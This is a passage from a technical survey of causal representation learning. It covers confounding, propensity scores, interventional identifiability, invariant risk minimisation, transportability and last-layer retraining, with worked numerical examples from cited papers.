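The theorems do not rule out gaining causal knowledge without a new experiment. They apply when a researcher has only observational data, makes no assumptions and wants exact answers about every intervention. Relaxing any of these conditions can help. For instance, data from several environments may contain causal evidence if the shifts between them resemble interventions.

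Most applied work relies on assumptions, and Stith and colleagues describe a common set for studies of treatments. Ignorability means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the treatment someone received is independent of how they would respond to each treatment. Positivity means that people with any given characteristics have some chance of receiving each treatment. The treatment must also be well defined, and one person's treatment must not affect another's outcome. Under these assumptions, backdoor adjustment recovers the effect. But observational data cannot confirm ignorability. For example, all four bar-image models generate the same data, but only the one in which both bars affect Y has no hidden confounder.

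Without such assumptions, the data may still limit the range of possible effects. A quarter of natural images have only a vertical bar, and 60% of these lead to Y=1, so 15% of all cases have both a lone vertical bar and Y=1. In the other 75% of cases, we do not know what would have happened with a lone vertical bar. The probability of Y=1 after painting could therefore be anywhere from 0.15, if Y would never have been 1 in those cases, to 0.9, if it always would have been. All four models fall within this range, and more data of the same kind would not narrow it.

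An instrumental variable, which influences the treatment but affects the outcome only through the treatment, can narrow such a range. Suppose a hospital offers a drug by lottery and 80% of the winners take it. Among the winners, we don't know the outcome with the drug only for the 20% who declined, so the range for the recovery rate with the drug is at most 20 percentage points wide.

Passive learning can use interventional data as well as observational data. If an experimenter paints bars on images at random and records the outcomes, a model trained on the log learns from interventions without acting itself. The log must include which images the experimenter painted, and the choice of images must not depend on anything else that predicts Y.

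In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), agents trained to imitate an expert's recorded experiments learned to experiment first and act afterwards. They applied this strategy successfully to causal links absent from the training data because they could intervene at test time. Language models also generalised such strategies from a few examples with explanations. The paper does not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning or that confounding stops being a problem, and it leaves open whether the results would hold without its simplifying assumptions.

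### Representations for estimating a treatment's effect

So far, the representation has compressed the input whose effects are in question. In studies of treatments, the cause is a treatment A, and the encoder compresses the covariates W, which are background variables such as a patient's age and diagnoses. The representation φ(W) then only has to remove confounding. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin showed in 1983 that a single number is enough for this, the propensity score:

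e(W) = P(A=1 | W)

Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and half of each group are old. Doctors give a drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, and take no account of age. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the probability of recovery is

P(recovery) = 0.7 − 0.3 × severe − 0.3 × old + 0.1 × drug

The drug raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points. But only 41% of treated patients recover, compared with 49% of untreated ones, because most treated patients are severely ill. Among patients with a propensity score of 0.8, 35% of the treated and 25% of the untreated recover; among those with a score of 0.2, 65% and 55% do. Comparing patients with the same score therefore gives the correct 10-point difference.

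The score contains no information about age, which affects recovery as much as severity does, so it is not statistically sufficient for recovery. It is still enough to estimate the average effect, because the doctors ignored age when deciding whom to treat, and treated and untreated patients with the same score therefore have the same mix of ages. In a randomised trial where every patient is equally likely to be treated, all patients have the same score, so even a constant representation is enough.

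*When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* (Cao, 2026) extends this idea to learned representations. A representation is balancing if the treatment is independent of W given φ(W). It is prognostic if the average outcome under each treatment depends on W only through φ(W). In the example, a prognostic representation must include age but can omit anything that influenced only the doctors' decisions, such as which ward had the drug in stock.

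If the covariates themselves are enough to remove confounding, either kind of representation identifies the average effect, but it may not identify effects on particular groups. If the drug worked only for old patients, adjusting for the propensity score would still give the correct average, but the score would not show which patients benefit.

### No covariate-only objective is enough

Health records can contain thousands of variables, so researchers often train an encoder to compress them into a few numbers from which they can be reconstructed, and then adjust for those numbers. Cao proves that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that the representation is good enough for causal purposes. The result covers every covariate-only objective, which is one that depends on the data only through the distribution of the covariates W. Examples include reconstruction error, objectives that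 contrast covariate records, and physics-based penalties on how the covariates change.

The proof constructs different worlds with the same covariates. If φ discards anything, some function of W varies even when φ(W) is fixed. Suppose this function, ρ, is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In one world, a coin flip decides the treatment and ρ affects nothing, so φ is adequate. In another, people with ρ=1 have a 75% chance of treatment and people with ρ=−1 have a 25% chance, and the outcome is

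Y = 2A + 2ρ + noise

Treating everyone would give an average outcome of 2. But ρ averages 0.5 among the treated, so adjusting for φ gives an estimate of 3. Since the covariates have the same distribution in both worlds, an objective that depends only on the covariates gives φ the same score in both. Only a representation that keeps all the information in W is adequate in every such world.

It is hardly surprising that an objective with no access to the treatment or the outcome cannot show which covariates matter for them. One might still expect nearly perfect reconstruction to leave little room for bias. Cao derives the bias for a linear model in which the encoder drops one covariate with variance v, which raises the squared reconstruction error by exactly v. Let γ be the covariate's effect on the treatment, b its effect on the outcome other than through the treatment, and s the variance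 of the noise in the treatment. The estimated effect of the treatment is then off by

bias = bγv / (γ²v + s)

With v = 0.01 and s = 1, the bias is about 0.01 if γ and b are both 1, but it is 1 if γ = 10 and b = 20. A small reconstruction error therefore does not limit the bias if the dropped covariate can have arbitrarily strong effects. Prior bounds on γ and b would limit it, but they would have to come from knowledge about the treatment and the outcome.

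Cao also ran simulations with 61 covariates, including one diagnosis that 10% of patients had. The diagnosis affected the treatment, the outcome and an intermediate variable, but a typical encoder dropped it because it contributed little to reconstruction. The simulations mainly aimed to estimate a mediation effect, the part of a treatment's effect that runs through an intermediate change such as early weight loss. When the diagnosis was a moderately strong confounder, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 37.5% of runs with 1,000 patients but 1.5% of runs with 3,000, because the larger sample narrowed the intervals around the wrong value. Adding the diagnosis and two other important covariates to the representation raised the figure for 3,000 patients to 96.5%.

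In the same setting, the bias was only 0.004 for the average treatment effect, compared with 0.186 for the mediation effect. Cao takes this to illustrate that mediation analysis requires more of a representation, which is true because randomising the treatment does not randomise the intermediate variable. But the design probably also contributed to the difference. The diagnosis lowered the outcome directly and raised the intermediate variable. If that variable raises the outcome, the two influences partly cancel in the average treatment effect.

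Better reconstruction sometimes came with more bias. An encoder with one dimension for each type of data reconstructed the covariates much worse than one with four, but its bias was 0.076, compared with 0.186 for the larger encoder. The smaller encoder's lower bias was probably luck. Losing other information gave it a bias of −0.107 when the diagnosis had no influence, which would offset much of the bias from dropping the diagnosis.

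A check that uses the treatment and the outcome did detect the problem. It tests whether adding the raw covariates to the representation improves predictions of the treatment, the intermediate variables or the outcome. With 3,000 patients, it flagged the four-dimensional encoder in every run when the diagnosis was a moderately strong confounder and in none when it was harmless. The check is in effect a test of statistical sufficiency for several targets at once. Passing it does not prove that a representation is sufficient, and it cannot detect an unmeasured confounder.

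### Do better predictors estimate effects better?

Even if the covariates contain all the necessary information, a model still has to use it well. In *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models known for strong predictions also help to estimate causal effects. They mainly tested TabPFN, a foundation model for tables, but also included a similar model, Mitra. TabPFN's developers train it once on millions of synthetic datasets, and it then makes predictions for a new table from labelled examples without further training.

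Each model estimated the propensity score and the expected outcome under each treatment, and a doubly robust estimator combined these estimates. Under suitable conditions, such an estimator approaches the true effect as the sample grows if either the propensity model or the outcome model is correct.

The first simulation had a treatment with a known effect and four confounders. The models received the confounders directly in the simple scenario and nonlinear transformations of them in the complex one. The table shows results for 1,200 people, averaged over 200 runs. Bias is a percentage of the true effect, and coverage is how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect.

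| Model | Bias, simple | Coverage, simple | Bias, complex | Coverage, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.9% | 98% | 6.0% | 93% |
| Mitra | 1.1% | 96% | 3.2% | 94% |
| Flexible ensemble of conventional models | 1.2% | 95% | 12.2% | 69% |
| Linear and logistic regression | 0.9% | 96% | 30.2% | 5% |

With 5,000 people, TabPFN's bias in the complex scenario fell below 2%, while the three conventional ensembles still had biases of 8–10%. The second simulation used real covariates from a study of 4,802 mother-child pairs, with simulated treatments and outcomes. Across 35 settings, TabPFN's bias in estimating the average effect averaged 0.8%, half that of the next best model.

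These results used cross-fitting, so each person's prediction came from a model that had not used that person's data. Without cross-fitting, TabPFN could memorise who had received the treatment. In samples of 200, it ranked a random treated person above a random untreated one at least 95% of the time without cross-fitting, compared with 70–72% with it. The more accurate predictions gave worse effect estimates because they pushed the propensity scores towards 0 and 1, which made treated and untreated people look less comparable than they were. Cross-fitting raised coverage in these samples by 27.5 percentage points in the simple scenario and 41.5 in the complex one.

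The study therefore supports using better predictive models to estimate effects, with cross-fitting as a precaution. But Weckstein and colleagues designed every simulation so that the measured covariates identified the effect. TabPFN could not compensate for a missing confounder. It might need fewer bar images to estimate the probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, but all four causal models would still fit those probabilities.

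### What interventional data add

Interventions can show which features affect Y, and they can also help an encoder separate the features. Suppose again that the two bars have shades c and s between 0 and 1. An encoder that outputs c + s and c − s loses no information about the shades, but each output depends on both bars.

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* that interventions can undo such mixing. In their setup, a polynomial g maps each value of the hidden factors z to a different input. An encoder and a polynomial decoder of the same degree as g learn to reconstruct the input. If the factors can vary in every direction, reconstruction alone recovers them up to a linear mixture and a shift.

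The proof depends on the degrees of the polynomials. With one factor and a quadratic decoder, both the encoder's output ẑ and its square must be polynomials in z of degree at most 2. If ẑ had degree 2, its square would have degree 4, so ẑ must be a linear function of z.

Now suppose someone adds images in which the vertical bar's shade is fixed, and trains the encoder to keep one output constant on them. That output has the form αc + βs + constant. Since c still varies in these images, the output can be constant only if α=0. It therefore equals the vertical bar's shade, up to scale and shift. No one needs to know which factor the intervention fixed, or at what value.

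A perfect intervention may instead let the factor vary while cutting it off from its causes. Ahuja and colleagues give the example of two balls in a box, where the first ball's position limits where the second can be. After a perfect intervention on the second ball, it can be anywhere in the box, regardless of where the first one is. The set of possible pairs of values, called the support, is therefore a rectangle.

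Mixing the factors usually destroys a rectangular support. For example, if c and s fill a square, then c + s and c − s fill a diamond. Requiring a rectangular support therefore discourages mixing. In general, the theorem separates groups of factors, and it isolates the intervened factor if that factor's range is independent of the range of every other factor. The factors can still be correlated, because only their ranges matter. Some imperfect interventions also work, as long as they make the range independent. The method needs no interventions if all the factors already have independent ranges in the observational data, but that is an additional assumption.

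Ahuja and colleagues tested the fixed-value method on simulated data. For polynomial data with 6 or 10 factors, one intervention per factor raised the average correlation between the recovered and true factors from 60–80% to 95–100%. For rendered images of two balls, where the polynomial assumption does not hold, one fixed value per factor gave correlations of 33–43%, and five gave 77–88%.

Separating the factors that generate an image does not determine their effects on Y. The interventions in this setup change those factors, while painting changes the image itself, and the two can affect Y differently. In the original bar-image model, the coin H1 is the factor behind the vertical bar. Turning the coin from tails to heads raises the probability of Y=1 from 0.25 to 0.75, but painting a vertical bar has no effect on Y. An encoder trained on interventions on the coin could therefore isolate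 the vertical bar perfectly, even though that bar is not the one to paint to change Y.

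## Invariance across environments as a substitute for interventions

Researchers who cannot run experiments may still have data from several environments, such as different hospitals, countries or years. A new law or measuring device can change a system much as an intervention would, so comparing environments might replace some experiments.

In a causal model, the mechanism that produces Y stays the same when other parts of the system change. If the environments differ only in those other parts, the distribution of Y given all of its direct causes is the same in every environment. The argument for using invariance in place of interventions relies on the converse, that a representation Z with the same P(Y | Z) in every environment should contain the causes of Y. The converse does not follow logically, because features that are not causes can be just as stable.

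Invariance works well as a substitute for interventions in a favourable case. Suppose three laboratories record the bar images. The first leaves the images alone, the second replaces the natural vertical bars in 20% of them with bars stamped on at random, and the third does so in 50%. Given a vertical bar, the probability of Y=1 is 75%, 70% and 62.5% respectively. Given a horizontal bar, it is 65% in all three laboratories, and without one it is 35%. Those are also the probabilities after someone paints or removes a horizontal bar. The analyst can therefore use invariance to identify the horizontal bar as the one that affects Y, and to find its effect, without knowing which images have stamps.

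### Testing every subset of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned the argument into a statistical test in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. For each subset of the features, they test whether one linear model predicts Y in every environment, with the same coefficients and the same error distribution, and with errors independent of the features in the subset. The direct causes of Y pass if no environment involves an intervention on Y itself and there is no hidden confounding. Other subsets may pass too, so the method returns only the features common to all passing subsets.

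For example, let X₁ be rainfall, Y the height of a river and X₂ the reading of a gauge, each measured as a deviation from its average. The river's height is the rainfall plus noise with variance 1, and the reading is the height plus noise with variance 1. Rainfall has variance 1 in region A and variance 4 in region B.

| Features used | Best prediction in A | Best prediction in B | Variance of the error (A, B) | Passes |
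|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2, 5 | No |
| Rainfall | X₁ | X₁ | 1, 1 | Yes |
| Gauge | 0.67X₂ | 0.83X₂ | 0.67, 0.83 | No |
| Both | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ | 0.5, 0.5 | Yes |

Rainfall is the only feature in both passing subsets, so the method returns rainfall. The pair of rainfall and the gauge passes because the gauge works the same way in both regions, even though it has no effect on the river. The pair also predicts better than rainfall alone, so someone who chose the most accurate invariant model would include the gauge and make bad predictions if anyone tampered with it.

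Taking the intersection makes the method conservative. If the test wrongly rejects the true set of causes at most 5% of the time, the output includes a non-cause at most 5% of the time. But the method can miss causes. If all environments are identical, even the empty set passes the test, so the method returns no causes.

The analyst does not need to know which variables the environments changed. Peters and colleagues illustrate this with gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varies more in the knockout data than in the observational data, so the empty set of predictors fails the invariance test. The difference is no longer significant given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, so YPL273W remains a possible cause of YMR321C's activity.

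Twenty features already have more than a million subsets. Images add a more basic problem, because individual pixels are rarely meaningful causes of anything.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed learning the invariant features instead of choosing them from a list. Their method, IRM, looks for an encoder on which one head is optimal in every training environment. With Rₑ for the average loss in environment e, the problem is

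minimise Σₑ Rₑ(f∘φ) over φ and f,

subject to f minimising Rₑ(f′∘φ) over all heads f′, for every e

The optimization problem has two levels because checking the constraint requires finding the best head for each environment. For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint requires the average of Y given Z to be the same in every environment, at least for values of Z that occur in all of them.

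That is weaker than requiring equal error distributions, and the difference matters in Arjovsky and colleagues' main example. It has the same structure as the river example, but the variance of the noise in Y changes along with the variance of rainfall. Both are 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The rainfall model's errors then differ between environments, so the subset test would reject rainfall, the true cause. IRM accepts it because the best coefficient for rainfall alone is 1 in both environments. A model that uses both features gives the gauge a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, so ERM on the pooled data would rely almost entirely on the gauge.

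Solving the two-level problem exactly is usually too hard, so the practical version lets the encoder output the prediction itself and fixes the head at "multiply by 1". It minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(φ) + λ (dRₑ(w·φ)/dw at w=1)² ]

The derivative measures whether scaling the predictions up or down would lower the loss in that environment. If it is zero in every environment, rescaling the predictions would not lower the loss in any of them. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy. In the example with variances of 10 and 20, the penalty is zero for exactly two linear predictors, the rainfall and a constant zero. Rainfall has the lower loss, so a large λ leads to the correct predictor.

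#### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues also built an image test, Colored MNIST. They label each handwritten digit by whether it is below 5, flip a random 25% of the labels, and then colour each digit red or green. The colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

A model that uses only the shape can be right 75% of the time in every environment, while one that uses only the colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. In the original 2019 experiment, ERM reached about 87% in training and 17% in the test, while IRM reached about 71% and 67%. Random guessing would get 50%. The result made IRM influential, but the task has only one spurious feature, and its strength clearly differs between the training environments.

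### Too few environments

Suppose Colored MNIST had a second spurious feature, a light or dark border. In the first environment, the colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and the border 80%. In the second, these rates are swapped. Neither feature is invariant on its own, but an encoder that only counts how many of the two point to "5 or more" is invariant, because swapping their reliabilities doesn't change the count's relationship to the label. For example, when both features point to "5 or more", the label agrees 97% of the time in both environments.

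An encoder that keeps both the shape and this count has a lower loss than one that keeps only the shape, so IRM selects it. The resulting model is about 92% accurate in training, but only about 15% accurate in a test environment where each mark agrees with the label 10% of the time. A third training environment with other reliabilities would show that the count is not invariant, but a third spurious feature could create a new combination that appears invariant.

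Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in a linear model, IRM can select spurious features unless there are more environments than spurious features. Photographs may contain hundreds of spurious features that an encoder could use, but few datasets come from hundreds of environments.

The positive guarantee also covers only simple models. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main theorem for IRM requires a linear encoder, a linear head, and sufficiently diverse environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that a nonlinear encoder can ignore the spurious features on inputs like those in the training data and use them everywhere else. Such an encoder nearly satisfies the IRM penalty in training but behaves like an ERM model in a sufficiently different environment.

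### Invariant features that are useless or not causes

A constant representation is invariant whenever Y has the same distribution in every environment. IRM avoids it only because its objective also penalizes prediction error, and a large enough weight λ on the invariance penalty may outweigh that term if training never finds the informative solution.

The river gauge is a more serious example because it is informative, and adding more regions with different rainfall would not exclude it.

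A shift in a hidden confounder can even make the cause fail the invariance test. Suppose all vertical bars are natural, and H1=1 in 50% of cases in one laboratory and 80% in another. The probability that Y=1 given both bars is 0.9 in both laboratories, but the probability given only that the image has a horizontal bar rises from 0.65 in the first laboratory to 0.80 in the second. A search for invariance therefore accepts an encoder that keeps both bars and rejects one that keeps only the horizontal bar, even though the horizontal bar is the cause.

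Environments therefore substitute for interventions only when they differ in the right mechanisms. Knowing whether they do requires at least a rough idea of the causal graph.

### When a bottleneck helps

Kartik Ahuja, Ethan Caballero and colleagues (2021) proposed adding an information bottleneck to IRM for cases where the invariant features contain all the information about Y. If Colored MNIST had no flipped labels, for example, the shape would determine the label and the colour would add no information. An encoder that kept both would be as invariant as one that kept only the shape, so the invariance constraint would not exclude the colour, and the head might still use it for badly written digits. A bottleneck removes the colour because dropping it compresses the representation without reducing accuracy.

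With flipped labels, the colour does add information, and the amount differs between environments, so the invariance constraint already excludes it.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that the bottleneck helps only if the training environments are sufficiently diverse. They prove that some head can be optimal in every environment if and only if the encoder keeps all the information about the invariant features, whatever else it keeps. The smallest encoder that is optimal in training usually violates this condition. For example, if every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, the animal's shape is redundant once the encoder has recorded the background, so compression removes it.

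Vuong and colleagues trained networks on three of the four styles in PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and tested them on the fourth. Raising the bottleneck's weight from 1 to 100 lowered average accuracy from 88.1% to 75.8%. Accuracy on photographs hardly changed, but on sketches it fell from 82.6% to 44.1%. A sketch has no texture or background, so a network that has dropped everything redundant in the other styles may have little left to classify it by.

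The reported average accuracies over five image benchmarks were 63.3% for ERM, 61.6% for IRM and 62.6% for IRM with a bottleneck. Averaging the network's weights over many training steps, which involves no causal reasoning, reached 66.9%. Adding IRM to weight averaging lowered accuracy to 65.4%.

### Two sources of error after a shift

An encoder can fail after a shift because it has dropped something useful or because it has kept something whose meaning changed. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, separate the two. They measure a model's error as the average number of extra bits it takes to record Y with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. For a deterministic encoder,

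test error = I_test(X;Y | Z) + D(P_test(Y | Z) ‖ f(Z))

The first term is the information about Y that the encoder loses under the test distribution. The second, the latent test error, measures how far the head's probabilities given Z are from the correct ones. For encoders with random outputs, the sum is an upper bound.

Applying the formula to the original Colored MNIST, with a head trained on the two training environments in equal parts, gives these errors in bits:

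| The encoder keeps | Information lost | Latent test error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Colour | 0.07 | 2.02 | 2.09 |
| Shape | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The encoder that keeps everything does much worse than a constant. Federici and colleagues prove that a trade-off is unavoidable when P(Y | X) changes, because no model can then have zero error on both distributions. But discarding information blindly can make performance worse, as it does for the encoder that keeps only the colour. Even the best encoder in the table loses 0.41 bits, because the colour is highly informative in the test environment to anyone who knows its meaning has reversed.

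### Which criterion suits which shift

Since the test data are not available in training, methods use the training environments to decide what to discard. Federici and colleagues compare three criteria. Independence requires the distribution of Z to be the same in every environment. Invariant prediction, which IRM aims for, requires the same P(Y | Z). Separation requires the same P(Z | Y). (They call invariant prediction "sufficiency", but it is a different property from statistical and causal sufficiency.)

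Diagnosing measles from a rash shows why separation can be the right choice. Suppose 90% of people with measles and 10% of other people have a rash. If 1% of patients have measles, about 8% of patients with a rash have it. During an outbreak in which 10% of patients have measles, that share rises to 50%. P(measles | rash) changes while P(rash | measles) stays invariant, and a doctor who knows how common measles has become can calculate the new P(measles | rash).

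To compare the criteria, Federici and colleagues made two variants of Colored MNIST, one in which digit frequencies vary across environments and another in which label frequencies vary.

| What differs between environments | Independence | Invariant prediction | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the link between colour and label | No help | Works | Works |
| Also how common each digit is | No help | Works | Fails |
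| Also how common each label is | No help | Fails | Works |

They first optimised each criterion directly, which is possible because only the digit and its colour matter. They then trained networks with popular methods based on the same criteria. IRM came close to the ideal result on the original dataset but was far from it on both variants. For the variant with different digit frequencies, invariant prediction is the right criterion, so IRM's approximations must have caused the gap. For the variant with different label frequencies, no encoder satisfies the criterion, so better optimisation would not help.

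### Deriving what carries over from a causal graph

A feature can be useful after a shift even if it fails all three criteria. Suppose 10% of patients in hospital A have a disease, and the hospital's test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 30% of healthy people. In hospital B, half of the patients have the disease, and a better test detects 90% of cases but gives a positive result for only 10% of healthy people. The probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease is 25% in A and 90% in B.

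Now a clinic opens with patients like those of hospital A and a test like that of hospital B. Bayes' rule gives the probability of disease after a positive result:

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Neither hospital's data contain this number, but we can calculate it because we know which mechanism the clinic shares with each hospital. A method that discarded the test result as unstable would predict 10% for everyone.

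Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (*Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, 2024) generalise this reasoning. They write the assumptions into a selection diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes that point to every mechanism that may differ between two environments. A representation Z is transportable if the diagram and the data from the source environments together determine P(Y | Z) in the target environment. An algorithm checks whether a representation is transportable and, if so, returns the formula for P(Y | Z) in the target environment.

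In the paper's main example, Y has one cause among the features, another feature is an effect of Y, and a third shares a hidden confounder with Y. In the target environment, the effect behaves as it does in one source environment, and the confounded feature behaves as it does in another. Combining pieces from both sources gives the correct P(Y | Z) for the target, which neither source gives alone. In simulations, ERM was only slightly better than guessing, even with more data. A model that used only the cause did better, and the transportable representation did better still with large samples. Purely causal features are therefore not always the best choice for prediction after a shift.

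Compression can also destroy transportability. Suppose P(Y | X) is the same in every environment and only the frequencies of the four kinds of bar image change. An encoder that records which bars are present is transportable, but one that records only the number of bars is not. The probability that Y=1 is 0.4 for an image with only a horizontal bar and 0.6 for an image with only a vertical bar, so the prediction for "one bar" depends on the unknown relative frequency of these two kinds of image.

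The diagram is often unknown. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that, under two assumptions, a representation is then transportable exactly when it is invariant across the sources. The first is that every mechanism that is stable across the sources is also stable in the target. The second is that every invariance in the data follows from the graph rather than from coincidence. The count of colour and border marks violates the second assumption, since it is invariant only because two pairs of percentages happen to match.

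This is probably the best justification for methods such as IRM, but it supports only a conclusion about prediction, that P(Y | Z) will carry over to the target. That may well be true when Z is a river gauge reading, but it does not imply that changing Z will change Y.

### Choosing the criterion from the data

If different causal structures call for different criteria, a method might try to infer the structure. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) considers three structures, one for each of the criteria that Federici and colleagues compared. During training, the method measures how badly the encoder violates each criterion and mainly penalises the smallest violation. The idea is that an encoder can satisfy the right criterion and still predict well, whereas satisfying a wrong criterion forces it to discard useful information.

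On synthetic data with three environments, the method chose the right structure at least 95% of the time with 5,000 samples. For one of the structures, using two environments instead of three lowered the method's accuracy from 89% to 71.5% with 2,000 samples. On data simulated from published causal networks, the method was right in 75–95% of runs.

The results on images are harder to interpret. On Colored MNIST, Behnam and Wang report test accuracies of 27.2% for ERM, 21.3% for IRM and 45.2% for their method, all worse than random guessing. They attribute IRM's result to its enforcing the wrong criterion. But the environments differ only in the link between colour and label, so the shape satisfies all three criteria. A method that directly enforces the supposedly correct criterion, separation, also scored only 10.3%. The results for ERM and IRM varied by more than 10 percentage points between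 runs, so the gap between them may be due to chance.

Behnam and Wang also chose the penalty weight using accuracy on the test environment, which a real user could not do. Federici and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, which found that the success of these methods depends heavily on how researchers tune them.

On three image benchmarks with a fixed pretrained network, the new method beat ERM by 2.1 to 4.4 percentage points on average. But when Behnam and Wang trained the whole network on PACS and tested it on photographs, all three methods scored about the same, with 95.0% for theirs, 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM. The choice of structure on PACS also depended on the style they left out. It was invariant prediction for photographs and cartoons, and separation for paintings and sketches. In all four cases, a statistical test rejected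 even the best-fitting criterion.

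## Features a network encodes and features its output uses

Compression can make an encoder drop a cause, but a model can also fail after a shift when its encoder has kept everything it needs. Suppose an encoder keeps both bars of each image, and the head is a single linear layer trained on natural images. The head computes a score and turns it into a probability, with positive scores meaning that Y=1 is more likely than not. The best weights are

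score = −2.20 + 1.79C + 2.60S

This head gives the correct probabilities for all four kinds of natural image (0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9). Its score is positive exactly when the image contains a vertical bar, so its yes-or-no predictions are right 75% of the time.

Now someone replaces the natural vertical bars with bars stamped on at random. The guesses still follow the vertical bar, which no longer predicts anything, so accuracy drops to 50%. Fitting a new head to the stamped images, with the same encoder, gives

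score = −0.62 + 1.24C

The vertical bar's weight is now zero and accuracy is 65%, the best possible on these images. Federici and colleagues use a formula to split a model's error after a shift. By that formula, the encoder had lost 0 bits, and the old head caused the whole error of 0.26 bits.

### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) ran the same test on real networks in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network with ERM, then replaced its last layer with one fitted on a small dataset in which the spurious feature did not predict the label.

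The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the wrong kind of background. A network that used only the background would be right about 95% of the time in training and always wrong on the mismatched images. Average accuracy hides such failures, so researchers divide the data into groups by label and spurious feature and report the accuracy on the worst group.

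| Dataset | What the network predicts | Spurious feature | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Whether a celebrity has blond hair | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Mentions of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

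Training the new head for Waterbirds took only about 500 images. On all four datasets, the results were close to those of a leading method that trains the whole network and requires a group label for every training example. Ignoring a feature that usually helps lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points.

The original head did use the bird features. When Kirichenko and colleagues put the test birds on a plain grey background, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% without any retraining. For a network trained without any mismatched images, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. The score for a whole image was roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as the score for a bar image is the sum of the two bars' contributions. When the bird and the background favoured different classes, the background's contribution was often larger.

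#### Balancing the groups

Kirichenko and colleagues balanced their refitting data by taking the same number of examples from each group, rather than pasting in new backgrounds. Balancing is easier than intervening on the background, but the result can be slightly different.

Balancing the bar images means choosing natural images so that Y=1 in half of those with a vertical bar and half of those without. Fitting a head to this selection lowers the vertical bar's weight from 2.60 to 0.41 and leaves the horizontal bar's weight at 1.79. The head's guesses now depend only on whether an image has a horizontal bar, and they are right 65% of the time on stamped images. But the head still predicts a probability of 75% for an image with both bars and 67% for one with only a horizontal bar, when both should be 65%.

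Balancing also requires someone to decide which feature is spurious. If we balanced the bar images by the horizontal bar instead, the new head would still use the vertical one. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that we cannot identify the spurious feature from which one a network relies on. They reversed the Waterbirds task, so that the network had to predict the background and the bird was spurious. Trained without mismatched images, the network relied on the bird and had a worst-group accuracy of 36.1%, which rose to 92.7% when they removed the birds. The same photographs can therefore produce a network that relies too much on backgrounds or on birds, depending on the target.

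### Does ordinary training learn enough?

Many shifts have no single known spurious feature to balance. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) studied this more general case in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*. They trained an image network with ERM on several environments, froze its encoder, and fitted a new linear head to data that included examples from the test environment.

They call this "cheating" because a real user would not have those examples. They did it to find out whether the encoder or the head limited the network's performance. The refitted heads beat the best existing methods by around 10–15% and usually came close to a whole network trained with access to the test environment, though they fell about 5% short of it on a few environments.

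Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that methods that had underperformed on these benchmarks did much better, often beating ERM, when they trained only a head on the frozen features. This suggests that some of the disappointing results of invariance methods arise because it is difficult to train a whole network with them.

Both papers use "sufficient" to mean good enough for high accuracy, which is a weaker claim than statistical or causal sufficiency.

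In some cases, a new head is also clearly not enough. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network, trained to classify everyday photographs, rely more on shape and less on texture. On images whose shape and texture matched different objects, the original network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new head to images without their natural textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

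Pretraining the encoder also matters. The Waterbirds network was pretrained on ImageNet. Without pretraining, worst-group accuracy was 6.9% with the original head and 53.9% with a new one, probably because Waterbirds has too few images (under 5,000) for a network to learn what birds look like. On the much larger CelebA dataset, a network without pretraining still reached 85.0% with a new head.

### When networks ignore the harder feature

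Two years before these papers, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) had reached the much more pessimistic conclusion that networks can rely entirely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore all the others.

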